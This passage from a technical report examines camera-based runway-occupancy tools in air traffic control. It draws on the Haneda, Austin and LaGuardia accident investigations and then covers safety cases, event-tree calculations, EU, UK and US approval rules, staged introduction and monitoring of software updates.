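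Leaving off a doubtful label is easier to defend because the controller can ask the pilot. At an airport with 72 movements an hour, withholding one label in five would mean about 14 extra calls an hour. At ten seconds each, they would take a little over two minutes of radio time, which is tolerable unless they all come at once.

If the tool withholds a runway-clear report, the controller has to fall back on the radar procedure. That procedure needs a longer gap than the one between the aircraft already on approach, so the controller may have to send the next aircraft around. If this happened several times on a foggy morning, controllers would be under pressure to accept doubtful reports. It would be safer to set a visibility limit in advance, based on the range in which the tool has been shown to work. When visibility falls below that limit, the tower would widen the gaps and switch off the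 reports before the first aircraft is committed to a short gap.

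## Accident investigations on runway alerts and visibility

Accident investigators start with a collision or near miss and work back to what each person could see, what the equipment displayed and how much time was left, whereas researchers using a simulator choose the error and watch what the controller does. Three recent cases, at Tokyo, Austin and New York, involved a runway alert or a tower's view of the runway. They show how warnings work or fail in a real tower, but not how accurately cameras identify aircraft, because the surface displays at Tokyo and New York used radar and transponders, and Austin had no such display. Each case also raises the question of whether a working camera system would have given the controller new information in time to act on it.

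### Haneda, January 2024

On 2 January 2024, a Japan Airlines Airbus A350 landed at Tokyo's Haneda airport and struck a Japan Coast Guard Dash 8 standing on the runway. Five of the six people on the Dash 8 died, and all 379 on the A350 escaped. It was dark, but visibility was at least 10 kilometres.

The Japan Transport Safety Board (JTSB) has not finished its investigation, so its findings may change. The times below come from its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Interim Report* (2024).

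| Time | Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 17:44:56 | 151 | The controller clears the A350 to land |
| 17:45:14 | 133 | The controller tells the Dash 8 that it is "number one" and to taxi to the holding point |
| 17:46:11 | 76 | The radar facility asks the controller to accept closer spacing between later arrivals |
| 17:46:13 | 74 | The Dash 8 crosses the holding line |
| 17:46:20 | 67 | The runway warning comes on |
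| 17:46:46 | 41 | The Dash 8 is lined up on the centreline |
| 17:47:12 | 15 | A colleague at the radar facility asks what is happening with the A350 |
| 17:47:22 | 5 | The controller tells the next arrival to slow down |
| 17:47:27 | 0 | The A350 hits the Dash 8 |

The tower's ground display gave the warning. When something is past the holding line and an arriving aircraft is predicted to reach the threshold within 48 seconds, the runway turns yellow and the labels of the two aircraft change colour. The trigger depends on a predicted time, and in this case the warning came on about a minute before the A350 reached the threshold and stayed on for 68 seconds. Fourteen screens in the tower could show it, but it made no sound.

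The controller in charge of the runway did not notice whether the warning was displayed, and neither the ground controller nor the tower coordinator remembered seeing it. All three had stopped expecting anything useful from the system. It added a safety margin to allow for errors in the position data, so it sometimes warned of an aircraft on the runway when there wasn't one. It also warned during normal, safe operations. The JTSB doesn't give a rate for these false warnings, but Haneda handles about 1,300 movements a day. If only one movement in 1,000 set off a false warning, controllers would see about 480 a year.

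The tower had no rules on what to do when the warning appeared, no formal training on it, and no written material explaining how it worked. A similar system at New Chitose airport, which the defence ministry runs, had included a three-stage sound alarm since 2013.

The JTSB's second interim report (2025) describes a similar earlier case, from January 2001, in which passengers and cabin crew were injured when an airliner swerved to avoid another over the sea near Yaizu. Investigators found that controllers had no rules for responding to their conflict alert and had not been taught that it might not work as designed. The JTSB is now examining whether the aviation bureau had an effective way to evaluate the runway warning after introducing it and to gather controllers' opinions of it.

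The controller was busy while the warning was on, with five aircraft on the frequency and two more, bound for another runway, mixed in with them on the taxiway. The controller checked the ground display to answer the request about spacing. That display turned yellow nine seconds after the request came in, but the published times don't show whether the controller looked away just before the change or missed it. The controller then noticed an aircraft that had stopped behind another, remembered a wingtip collision in a similar position six months earlier, and began to think about moving one of them forward. The tower had a seat for monitoring aircraft movements, but it normally covered a different runway.

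A screen at the radar facility showed the Dash 8 apparently entering the runway, so the colleague there asked the controller about the A350. The question didn't mention the Dash 8, and the controller, who could see the A350 approaching normally, didn't understand why the colleague was asking.

A camera system would have added very little information at Haneda, because the existing system had already detected the Dash 8 and showed its position on the screen. A silent box on another screen would probably have been no more effective than the silent warning that turned the runway yellow. Labeling the box with the aircraft's name wouldn't have helped either, since the controller knew which aircraft the Dash 8 was and believed it was waiting at the holding point.

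The controller had time to act on the warning. Under the assumptions of the earlier false-"clear" timeline, a controller must notice a problem about 21 seconds before the arriving aircraft reaches the threshold. The Dash 8 stood about 560 metres down the runway, so the A350 crossed the threshold roughly eight seconds before the collision. The controller therefore needed to notice the problem by about 29 seconds before the collision, when the warning had been on for 38 seconds. By this estimate, the radar facility's question came 14 seconds too late, although crews can break off a landing later with less margin.

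The case also shows that a runway-clear report can become outdated after a landing clearance. The Dash 8 crossed the holding line 77 seconds after the controller had cleared the A350 to land, so a report of "clear" when the controller gave the clearance would presumably have been correct. To prevent the collision, the system would have had to reverse that report with an audible alarm.

A developer also cannot assume that a camera would have seen the Dash 8 easily. From behind, all its lights were white, and it stood among white lights set into the runway. To study what the A350's pilots could have seen, the JTSB put another Dash 8 on a runway at Chubu airport on a moonless night in March 2025 and filmed it from a small aeroplane and a helicopter on the approach path. It repeated the test with red lights on the aircraft and with the aircraft moved off the centreline. The JTSB was still analysing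 the results in December 2025. A developer could use the same design to test a runway camera.

A Japanese government panel proposed adding a sound to the silent warning, according to ABC News' *Japanese government panel proposes air traffic control measures to boost safety*. It also called for runway status lights, which are embedded in the pavement and warn pilots and drivers without waiting for a controller. Adding a sound would not reduce the number of false warnings, and controllers may find several false alarms a week harder to tolerate as sounds than as colours.

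### Austin, February 2023

Nobody at Haneda used the information on the display. The controller at Austin, Texas, had no display of the airport surface and couldn't see the surface either. Visibility on the morning of 4 February 2023 was a quarter of a mile in freezing fog, according to the preliminary findings quoted in AeroInside's *Fedex B763 and Southwest B737 at Austin on Feb 4th 2023*. Traffic was extremely light.

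The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the sequence in *Air Traffic Control Issues, Lack of Safety Technology Led to Near-Collision* (2024). Just after 6:34, the controller cleared a FedEx Boeing 767 to land when it was about six minutes away. He later cleared a Southwest Boeing 737 to take off from the same runway. The NTSB's *Runway Incursion and Overflight* found that he assumed the 737 would be gone before the 767 arrived, and that the two aircraft came closer together than the required two miles.

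ABC 17 News reported that the controller told investigators he could not see the 737 as it taxied to the runway and had expected it to take off more quickly. The Southwest crew had not told him that they needed extra time on the runway before starting their take-off roll. The FedEx first officer saw the outline of the 737 through the fog and called for a go-around at about 150 feet, which is about nine seconds from the threshold on a standard approach. In opening remarks at a round table, the NTSB (2023) gave an early figure of 115 feet for the closest distance between the two aircraft, which carried 131 people in total.

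The contributing causes listed by the NTSB included the FAA's failure to require surface detection equipment at Austin, its failure to require direct alerts to flight crews, and controllers' lack of recent training in poor visibility. The NTSB made seven new recommendations to the FAA and repeated five old ones. Its press release headlined the recommendation for a system to warn both controllers and pilots of potential conflicts.

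Cameras might have helped most in this case, but only if they were close to the aircraft. With visibility of about 400 metres, a camera 200 metres from the 737 would have captured about a fifth of the aircraft's contrast, and one on a distant tower almost none. These figures are only a rough guide because it was before sunrise, when an aircraft's lights matter more than the contrast of its fuselage. Still, a digital tower with a single camera mast would probably have shown the controller the same fog he saw through the window.

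Even a good picture would have needed some interpretation. An aircraft waiting to take off is supposed to be on the runway, so an alert that the runway was occupied would only have confirmed what the controller already assumed. He didn't know that the 737 wasn't moving yet. A useful system would have had to measure the 737's speed, compare that with the time until the 767 arrived, and warn him that the take-off would be too late. An aircraft on approach takes about 50 seconds to fly the last two miles, so a warning when the 767 was two miles out would have given the controller nearly 30 seconds to notice it before the latest comfortable moment in the timeline.

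Surface radar could have supplied the same information, and fog affects it far less than it affects a camera. The Austin incident therefore strongly supports having some kind of surface surveillance, but supports choosing cameras less strongly. Holding the 737 until the 767 had landed would have been a simpler precaution, and the controller said afterwards that he could have done so.

### LaGuardia, March 2026

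A regional jet operating as Air Canada Express Flight 8646 hit a fire truck while landing at New York's LaGuardia airport at 23:37 on 22 March 2026. The airport had both runway status lights and surface surveillance with an alert function. The NTSB's *Jazz Aviation, Air Canada Express Flight 8646 Collides with Fire Truck* (2026) reports that the captain and first officer died and that 39 people went to hospital, six of them with serious injuries. All findings so far are preliminary. The latest official ones date from 23 April 2026, and in March the NTSB expected its final report to take 12 to 24 months.

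The fire truck was one of seven vehicles responding to an emergency on another aircraft, and none of the seven had a transponder. The surveillance system, ASDE-X, didn't identify the truck and gave no alert. According to the preliminary report, quoted by The Daily Beast, ASDE-X could not "uniquely identify each of the seven responding vehicles or reliably determine their positions". Narcity's *Watchdog report confirms truck involved in Air Canada plane crash* (2026) reports that the system displayed two radar targets instead of seven at the time of the accident. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, had explained in March that the vehicles were so close together that their radar targets kept merging and separating, which left the system without a reliable track (AsiaOne, *US safety agency says tracking system failed at LaGuardia jet collision*).

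At 23:35:07, about two minutes before the collision, the controller cleared the jet to land. *ASDE-X Failed To Alert in LaGuardia Runway Collision* (Wilder, 2026) reports from the NTSB's March briefing that the jet was descending through 100 feet when he cleared the truck to cross the same runway. An aircraft at that height is about ten seconds from touching down, and this one touched down roughly two seconds before the impact. Early accounts differ on the exact seconds, but the collision probably happened less than 20 seconds after the crossing clearance.

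Two other defences failed to stop the truck. The red lights at the runway entrance stayed on until about three seconds before the collision. This is close to the system's design, which switches them off two to three seconds before a landing aircraft reaches each intersection. The published findings don't explain why the truck passed the lights. The controller also called for the truck to stop. According to The Straits Times' *NTSB says runway safety system did not activate*, one of the two firefighters on board heard "stop stop stop" but didn't know whom it was meant for. When the call came again with the truck's name, he realised it was for them, then saw that they were already on the runway.

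Cameras might have separated the seven vehicles where the radar could not. But vision software can also put vehicles that are close together in one box, and a line of trucks seen from the side hides most of its members. It was also night, and flashing beacons could make it harder to see where one truck ended and the next began. A test with a single truck on an empty runway, the easiest kind to stage, wouldn't reveal any of these problems. Developers should also test a convoy with its beacons on, and score whether the software counts the vehicles correctly.

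Even perfect detection would have come very late. The controller knew the truck was there because he had just cleared it to cross, and he seems to have realised his mistake within seconds. An alert triggered when the truck crossed the holding line might have sounded after his first call to stop. Homendy said it was unclear whether any alert would have prevented the collision, because it happened so fast. A warning that took 7.7 seconds, AIRHILT's average, would have used up much or all of the time the truck had to stop.

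An earlier alert would have been better. The runway was reserved for a landing aircraft for nearly two minutes, and software with access to that clearance could have alerted the controller as soon as they gave a conflicting one. This would have required a record of clearances or a system that could interpret radio calls, but not a camera.

Transponders are a simpler way to identify vehicles than cameras. In May 2025, the FAA urged airports with systems like LaGuardia's to fit them to vehicles (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). After the accident, the airport's operator announced that it would put them on fire trucks and other rescue vehicles at the region's three main airports (Fortune, 2026). Cameras would then serve as a back-up to transponders, which are cheaper.

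### The limits of accident evidence

It would be easy to conclude from Haneda and LaGuardia that runway alerts don't work, but this doesn't follow. When an alert works, there is usually no accident, so the successes rarely appear in accident reports. Let *s* be the share of dangerous conflicts in which the alert works, *a* the chance that a conflict ends in an accident when it works, and *b* the chance when it fails. Then:

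share of accidents in which the alert failed = (1 − s) × b / ((1 − s) × b + s × a)

Suppose that *a* is 0.1% and *b* is 10%. An alert that works in 95% of conflicts will have failed in 84% of the accidents, and one that works in only half of conflicts will have failed in 99% of them. If investigators looked at three accidents, the chance that the alert had failed in all three would be 59% with the good system and 97% with the poor one. Three failures would therefore barely help them tell the two systems apart.

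Accidents per conflict would distinguish the systems much better, because the poor system's rate is more than eight times as high in this example. Calculating that rate requires a count of all conflicts, including those that ended harmlessly, which investigators don't produce. By late May 2023, the United States had recorded 365 runway incursions that year, and the NTSB was investigating six of them. Those six were far from a random sample, because the agency concentrates on the most dangerous events. Near misses like Austin add a little evidence, but investigators selected those too because they nearly became accidents.

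Hindsight also distorts the cases. The 68-second warning was a change of colour on one of several things the controller had to watch, and such changes had often meant nothing. It looks impossible to miss only when it is listed in a table of events. Similarly, the meaning of the radar facility's question is obvious only to a reader who knows where the Dash 8 was. The same bias affects judgments about whether a camera would have helped, because anyone designing for a known accident can choose the right position and trigger. The fair test is whether an airport would have bought that camera for that position before the accident, and how many false alarms the same trigger would have produced on ordinary days.

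Investigations also rely on memory, which can be wrong. The Dash 8's captain remembered being told to line up on the runway and wait, but the radio recording contains only the instruction to taxi to the holding point. Investigators could correct his account because the frequency was recorded, but they have no recording of where a controller was looking. The evidence that Haneda's controllers distrusted their warning comes from what they told investigators after the collision, and they might have described it differently the day before.

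Such candour depends on trust. The JTSB limits what it publishes to protect people who gave information in good faith. In August 2026, two LaGuardia controllers were at risk of losing their jobs over the collision, according to an Associated Press report carried by Noovo Info's *Camion percuté par un avion à LaGuardia* (2026). The threat to their jobs may make controllers elsewhere less willing to admit that they ignore an alarm, which is the kind of information a developer most needs.

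Accident reports are good at revealing failures nobody had thought to test for, such as a convoy that merges into two targets. To learn how often those failures occur, an airport has to count its ordinary warnings. Haneda's system logged the time of its warning to the second, so similar logs could show how often a warning appears, how often something really is on the runway when it does, and how often the controller then acts. Wickens and colleagues did this with radar tracks for conflict alerts between airports. An airport that monitors a camera system after approval could collect the same figures from the first false alarm onward.

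## Safety cases and the rules for approval

Before controllers may rely on a system, somebody has to argue from the test results that a particular use is safe enough, and somebody else has to accept that argument. The air traffic provider, such as NATS, normally writes the argument as a safety case, using the manufacturer's tests and its own. The regulator then decides whether to examine the safety case and whether to approve it.

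### A safety case for one message

Suppose low cloud surrounds an airport's tower on about twelve days a year, and that 8,000 aircraft land on those days in total. Controllers leave 112 seconds between landings in cloud. They want to reduce this to 90 seconds by using cameras below the cloud to report when the runway is clear. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Part of the safety case | Content |
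|---|---|
| Claim | With a runway-clear report and a radar check, controllers can land aircraft 90 seconds apart, with less than one conflict in 100 years |
| Operating conditions | Tower in cloud, visibility of at least 1,500 metres at camera height, day or night, airliners only, no snow, all exit cameras working |
| Hazards | A "clear" report while the tail is over the runway; a report about the wrong aircraft; a frozen picture; a correct report that goes out of date; loss of the system while aircraft are closely spaced |
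| Required error rates | At most one false "clear" in 10,000 landings; at most one missing report in 500; reports stop within two seconds of a video fault |
| Evidence | Shadow trial with independent ground truth, staged runs with towed aircraft, deliberate faults, simulator experiment with controllers |
| Independent barriers | The radar check and the arriving crew's own view of the runway |
| Withdrawal | The system sounds an alarm and shows no report, and controllers return to 112 seconds |

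A conflict here means that an arriving aircraft crosses the threshold while part of the previous one is still on the runway. Most conflicts would not end in a collision.

The operating conditions are the easiest part of a safety case to overstate. The table includes night, so the evidence has to include enough night landings. If the trial had only 40 night landings in low cloud, all without error, the upper bound on the false-clear rate at night would be about 7%. The provider would have to remove night from the claim or collect more data.

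The report in this example covers only the landed aircraft, so controllers still need another way to know about vehicles. To cover vehicles too, a provider would need a second error rate and a second set of tests.

Withdrawing the system needs the most planning, because it may fail just after an aircraft has landed, with others 90, 180 and 270 seconds behind. The nearest is about three and a half nautical miles out and already at its landing speed, so it can't delay its landing by 22 seconds. It has to go around unless the controller can confirm by other means that the runway is clear. If it goes around, the next aircraft lands 180 seconds after the first. The aircraft 270 seconds out has to land 22 seconds later than planned, which it can probably do by slowing down early. The safety case therefore has to show that controllers can handle one go-around and several speed changes at once, which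 the provider can test in a simulator.

### From a false "clear" to a conflict

An event tree starts with an error and multiplies it by the chance that each later barrier fails to stop it.

| Step | Chance | Expected number per year |
|---|---|---|
| Landings in low cloud | | 8,000 |
| The system reports "clear" too early | 1 in 10,000 | 0.8 |
| The runway is still occupied when the next aircraft arrives | 25% | 0.2 |
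| The radar check doesn't reveal the error | 10% | 0.02 |
| The arriving crew doesn't see the other aircraft in time | 40% | 0.008 |

The result is one conflict in 125 years, which meets the claim. The 10% figure for radar accounts for the difficulty of locating an aircraft's tail by radar.

This calculation assumes that whatever caused the false report has no effect on the radar check. That would not hold if the camera software steadied its tracks with aircraft positions from a data server that also feeds the radar display. A fault in the server could place the landed aircraft 50 metres farther along than it really is, and both the software and the radar display would then wrongly show the runway as clear.

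If β is the share of false "clear" reports that come from such a shared fault, and *r* is the chance that the radar check misses any other false report, then:

chance that the radar check misses the error = β + (1 − β) × r

| Share of false reports from the shared fault | Radar check misses | Conflicts per year | One conflict every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.008 | 125 years |
| 10% | 19% | 0.015 | 66 years |
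| 30% | 37% | 0.030 | 34 years |
| 100% | 100% | 0.080 | 12.5 years |

With even a 10% share, the provider could no longer claim less than one conflict in 100 years. With a 30% share, it would have to cut the false-clear rate to about one in 30,000 to meet the claim again. Demonstrating that rate would take about 90,000 landings in low cloud without an error, or 11 years, so disconnecting the camera software from the server would be far easier.

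Barriers can also be weakened by causes other than shared equipment, such as controllers' habits and the weather. If controllers grow used to correct reports and skip half of their radar checks, the radar check misses 55% of the errors, the same as if half the false reports came from a shared fault. If the cloud base drops, the crew sees the runway later, and the cameras may lose contrast at the same time. A safety case should therefore include a separate calculation of the tree for the worst weather it allows.

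### Can testing support the claim by itself?

The event tree allows about one conflict in a million landings, a rate too low for any airport to demonstrate by counting conflicts. The false-clear rate of one in 10,000 is easier to demonstrate, requiring 30,000 low-cloud landings without an error, or almost four years. Engineers disagree about how far such statistics can support a safety claim when the software has learned its task from examples.

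Those who favour testing point out that there is no good alternative for a neural network. In conventional software, engineers can trace each requirement to the lines of code that meet it, but nobody can do this with a network's millions of learned numbers. The best evidence is therefore how the network performs on cases like the ones it will meet. A runway camera records every landing, so the supply of cases is unusually good. The remaining problem is to show that the test cases represent later ones. EASA commissioned a two-year research project, MLEAP, from Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the company Numalis to look for methods that EASA could accept. According to an EASA paper for regulators in Asia and the Pacific (EASA, 2026), the project examined how well a network handles new cases, whether its data are complete, and how it copes with disturbances.

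The opposing argument is that a statistical bound holds only while operating conditions resemble those in the test, and that a network, unlike a worn mechanical part, may give no sign that it is operating outside the conditions it was trained for. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to "black box" systems. An American research report on airborne systems, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), describes uncertainty about how to certify machine learning with confidence. On this view, the provider should assume that the network will sometimes fail and add simpler safeguards, such as a laser beam across the runway exit.

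Barriers greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. About 300 trials without a failure support a failure rate below one in 100. Two barriers with that rate would together fail less than once in 10,000 times, and supporting that figure would take 600 trials instead of 30,000. But multiplying the two rates is valid only if the barriers fail independently, which is difficult to test. If the trial produced ten false "clear" reports and the radar check caught all of them, the check could still miss up to 26% of such reports, which would mean a conflict every 48 years.

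Barriers still require statistics, but mainly to show that they fail independently, which engineers can also investigate in other ways. They can list every power supply, clock, data feed and map that two barriers share, then make each one fail on purpose. Nobody can inspect a neural network for its next error in the same way. Independent barriers are therefore a better basis for claiming very low failure rates, with testing used to put a bound on each barrier's rate.

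### Binding rules in the European Union

Under Regulation (EU) 2017/373, an air traffic provider must notify the regulator of any change to its "functional system", meaning its people, procedures and equipment together, and assess the change before using it. The provider has to identify hazards, analyse the risk, and cover both the transition and operation with part of the system out of service. It also sets safety criteria, which can be numbers or a comparison with the existing service. It must show that the change will meet them and state what it will monitor afterwards.

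The regulator must review a change if the safety argument for it is likely to be complex or unfamiliar and the consequences could be serious. The provider can't use that change until the regulator has approved the argument. A runway-clear report from a neural network would meet both conditions at most airports. The regulator might not have to review camera labels that only save controllers a glance, although the provider would still have to assess them.

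Separate rules cover the equipment. EASA's *NPA 2025-06* (2025) explains that Regulation 2023/1768 covers certification and declarations for air traffic equipment, while Regulation 2023/1769 covers approval of the organisations that design or produce it. EASA certifies equipment that helps controllers separate aircraft or prevent collisions. For some other equipment, an approved manufacturer can declare that its design complies. On a plain reading, a system that reports when the runway is clear to support landing clearances needs certification. The same cameras might face less demanding requirements if they only provided a picture of the apron, so a supplier should settle the intended use with EASA early.

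Neither set of rules has requirements specific to machine learning, but EASA lists all three regulations among those it intends to amend. As a first step, EASA published NPA 2025-07 on 10 November 2025, which proposes detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness. The specifications respond to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, a further proposal for the separate fields of aviation was to follow. EASA was still presenting NPA 2025-07 as a proposal in September 2026, so it isn't yet binding.

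### European guidance and standards

EASA classifies AI systems by how much they leave to people. At Level 1, the software helps a person gather information or decide. At Level 2, it decides or acts itself under human oversight, and at Level 3 it may work with little or no human intervention. Software that reports that a runway is clear is at Level 1, because the controller still decides whether to clear the next aircraft. Software that issued the clearance while a controller watched would be at Level 2.

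These levels don't measure danger very well. A wrong Level 1 message can lead a controller to send an aircraft onto an occupied runway if the controller has no other way to check it. EASA partly addresses this by asking for more assurance where users rely more heavily on a system. It suggests that an organisation's AI tool may need no formal qualification if somebody checks all its output fully and independently, but does need it if people rely on unchecked output for a safety task. If the same logic applied to the example airport, dropping the radar check would require new evidence even if the software hadn't changed. EASA also warns that putting a human "in the loop" isn't enough.

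EASA gives more detailed advice in its AI concept papers. The second issue, from March 2024, covers Levels 1 and 2. In June, EASA (2026) proposed a third issue that adds Level 3 and more AI techniques, and it took comments until 12 August. A developer can use these papers to plan its evidence, but they are only guidance.

The main European standard for the cameras is the ED-240 series from EUROCAE, which describes its standards as recommendations that become official policy only when governments adopt them. The 2018 edition, ED-240A, sets firm limits for the video, including a delay of no more than one second and a failure warning within two seconds. It also recommends that critical failures be at least 20,000 hours apart on average and that repairs take no more than two hours. Together, these would keep the system available 99.99% of the time, with about 53 minutes of unplanned repairs a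 year. A system that meets this availability target can still display the wrong call sign.

ED-240A lets the provider set most of the performance requirements for visual tracking. The provider fills in a table of which objects the software must follow, where, and how often it may lose them. One sample entry allows the software to lose an aircraft for three to five seconds once every 30 seconds, from the final approach until the aircraft leaves the runway. EUROCAE labels this as an example only, and it would be a poor requirement for a runway-clear report, since an aircraft can cross the edge of the runway in that time. ED-240A sets no numerical limit on unwanted boxes and has controllers judge whether they are acceptable.

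The standard excludes identification because, according to EUROCAE, cameras alone can hardly identify an aircraft unless they can read its registration. Its reference tests also take place in clear daylight with at least 20 kilometres of visibility, which EUROCAE chose as the least challenging conditions. A system that fails these tests will probably fail in other conditions too, but passing them doesn't show that it works in low cloud.

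The current edition, ED-240B, adds data from radar, ADS-B and other surveillance. These data could improve labels, but they also create more opportunities for the shared faults in the event tree. EUROCAE now includes AI in the working group's remit and lists a further edition, ED-240C, as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

A joint committee of EUROCAE and the American standards body SAE International is writing a separate standard for machine learning, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The draft went out for public consultation in August 2025. It describes how to develop and check a learned system, including one for air traffic control, but doesn't set a pass mark for recognising aircraft. According to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE to the FAA, the first version covers only networks that learn from labelled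 examples and stop learning before they enter service. That version also leaves out human factors and the most demanding safety levels. The committee was aiming to publish in June 2026, so a buyer whose supplier cites the standard should ask whether it used the final text or a draft.

### The United Kingdom and the United States

The United Kingdom kept Regulation 2017/373 in its own law when it left the EU, so NATS must still produce a safety assessment for a change at Heathrow. The EU's 2023 equipment rules came after the UK left and don't apply there. The CAA's advice on digital towers, *Remote tower operations* (2021), adopts EASA's guidance as it stood at the end of 2020, but a third issue of that guidance has applied in the EU since April 2023. The CAA document covers remote towers in general and isn't a standard for machine learning. A developer therefore can't assume that evidence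 prepared for one regulator will satisfy the other.

In the United States, the FAA both regulates aviation and provides air traffic control. It must approve a digital tower's design and then the installed system at the airport. For the planned tower at Montgomery County Airpark in Maryland, AIN reports that the FAA must complete an environmental review, establish the airspace and commission the system before controllers can use it. Commissioning checks a single installation, so it could include local tests of camera labels, but the FAA's published draft requirements don't include any.

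The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, sets out principles and priorities for finding a method to assure the safety of AI. The FAA acknowledged that the industry lacked one, according to Unmanned Airspace's *FAA's initial roadmap for AI safety assurance*. *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (Weitering, 2024) notes that the roadmap, unlike EASA's, has no dates for AI milestones. The FAA also planned a policy statement asking applicants to disclose their use of AI early, and expected to be directly involved in AI projects because they are new or unusual. This is sensible while no agreed method exists, but applicants will find it hard to predict what evidence the FAA will want.

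A newer policy from the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026), the FAA's parent department, covers internal uses of AI by the department's staff and doesn't set requirements for companies the department regulates. FAA controllers are department staff, so the FAA would need to decide whether a tower tool counts as an internal use.

| Document | Status in late 2026 | Required accuracy for camera identification |
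|---|---|---|
| Regulation 2017/373 | Binding in the EU, with a British version | None; the provider sets its own criteria |
| Regulations 2023/1768 and 2023/1769 | Binding in the EU | None |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | None; it concerns aviation AI in general |
| EASA's AI concept papers | Guidance, with the third issue still proposed | None |
| EUROCAE's ED-240 series | Recommendation, with a new edition in draft | None in the 2018 edition |
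| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Recommendation once published | None; it describes a process |
| FAA's draft digital-tower requirements | Draft from 2024, with final criteria used for approvals | None in the draft |
| FAA's AI roadmap | Strategy | None |
| CAA's remote-tower guidance | Guidance | None |

The ETSI standard for airport surface surveillance sets requirements for identification, but for systems that read transponders. A provider could use these requirements as a starting point for a camera system that takes its labels from transponders. It would still have to justify them for its own airport, because a wrong label matters more where several aircraft of one airline queue together.

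### Three stages of reliance

There is no official pass mark, so the provider and regulator have to agree on one for each use. Introducing the system in stages helps because each stage can supply evidence for the next.

| | Shadow mode | Advisory use with the old spacing | Limited reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence needed to start | Tests on local video, staged runs and deliberate faults | At least a year of shadow mode with an explanation for every false "clear", plus a simulator experiment | An error bound that meets the claim in the permitted weather, plus proof that controllers still check the radar |
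| Controller's duties | None; the controller doesn't see the output | Use the radar procedure for every clearance and report disagreements | Check each report against radar, stay within the weather limits, and widen the gaps if the system withdraws |
| Stopping rule | End the trial if false "clear" reports exceed an agreed number | Switch off the display after any false "clear" until engineers explain it | Return to the old spacing after any false "clear", silent failure or breach of the weather limits |
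| Who may suspend use | The engineers or the provider's safety manager | Any controller for their own position, and the supervisor for the whole tower | The same people, plus the safety manager and the regulator |

The agreed number in the first stopping rule affects how often the trial rejects an acceptable system. A system that gives exactly one false "clear" in 10,000 landings would average 0.8 a year in low cloud at the example airport. It would have a 55% chance of giving at least one in a given year, so a rule that ended the trial after a single error would reject an acceptable system more often than not. If the limit is three in a year, that system has a 5% chance of reaching it, and a system five times worse has a 76% chance. The provider can also investigate every error, since even one may reveal a dangerous fault.

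The last stage can begin before the provider has enough evidence for 90-second gaps if it starts with longer gaps and shortens them as the evidence grows. Suppose the system completes one year in low cloud without a false "clear". The upper bound on false "clears" is then three in 8,000 landings, or three a year. With 90-second gaps, the event tree gives up to one conflict every 33 years, which is too many. Suppose that starting with 107-second gaps would reduce the chance that the runway is still occupied when the next aircraft arrives from 25% to 8%. The same bound gives 3 × 0.08 × 0.1 × 0.4, or just under one conflict in 100 years. Since those 8,000 landings come from only about twelve days, the regulator might reasonably ask for a second year.

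Suspending the tool should be easy, but restarting it should require the agreement of the safety manager, who shouldn't be responsible for delays. Switching the tool off on a busy morning creates delays at once, and managers may want it back before anyone knows what went wrong. If the fault contradicts a claim in the safety case, such as the radar's independence, the regulator should see the revised argument before the restart.

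### Updates, new cameras and drift

A safety case describes one version of the system. Retraining a neural network can change its output in all conditions, including those the engineers weren't trying to improve, so even a small update needs the full set of tests. If the update affects the functional system, the provider also has to treat it as a change under Regulation 2017/373. The network shouldn't continue learning while controllers use it, because its behaviour could then change without a new version to test.

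If the provider has kept the raw video and ground truth from 30,000 low-cloud landings, it can replay them through each updated version within days instead of waiting another four years. If the new version gives no false "clear" in the replay, the result again supports a rate below one in 10,000, as long as the developer has never used those recordings for training or tuning. The provider should therefore withhold the recordings from the developer, report only the score, and add new landings regularly.

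Leaving a known security weakness open may be riskier than installing an update that nobody has fully tested. The provider can install an urgent update at once and return to advisory use with the old spacing until the replay is finished. It should keep the previous version ready in case the update fails.

Replaying archived pictures doesn't work for a new camera, because they came from the old one. A different lens or sensor changes the colours, the noise and the shape of the runway in the image. The best approach is to mount the new camera beside the old one and run both until there are enough landings to compare. If the old camera has already failed, controllers can return to the previous spacing for aircraft using that exit while the other exits continue as before.

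Performance can also drift when nobody has changed the system. Airlines repaint their fleets, builders put up a hangar, and a lens loses its coating. False "clear" reports are too rare to reveal this. If their number doubled from 0.8 to 1.6 a year, the provider might need many years to notice. It should watch more frequent signs, such as missing reports, low confidence scores, and differences between the camera and radar positions.

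For example, if the system normally withholds 2% of its reports in clear weather, a day with 650 landings should have about 13 missing reports. Chance alone would rarely produce more than 24. Engineers should look for a cause after any day above that limit, and the system should return to advisory use after several such days in a row. The comparison has to allow for weather, since one foggy hour could push the number over the limit. The provider can also check a random sample of reports against close-range video every month, which would find errors that don't affect any of these signs.

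Controllers can report problems that the logs miss, such as a label that hides a taxiing aircraft or, as at Haneda, a warning they no longer trust. The provider should ask them about such problems regularly and make reporting quick. One button could save the last two minutes of video, radar and radio, and the controller could add an explanation after the shift.

EU Regulation 376/2014 requires organisations to report certain safety occurrences to the authorities within 72 hours of learning about them. A false "clear" that leads to a go-around would be an obvious candidate. One that the controller catches immediately may seem too minor to report, but it is useful evidence for the event tree because it shows that a barrier worked. The provider should count both kinds and share them with the manufacturer and other airports that use the same software, since those airports may have no other warning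 of the error.
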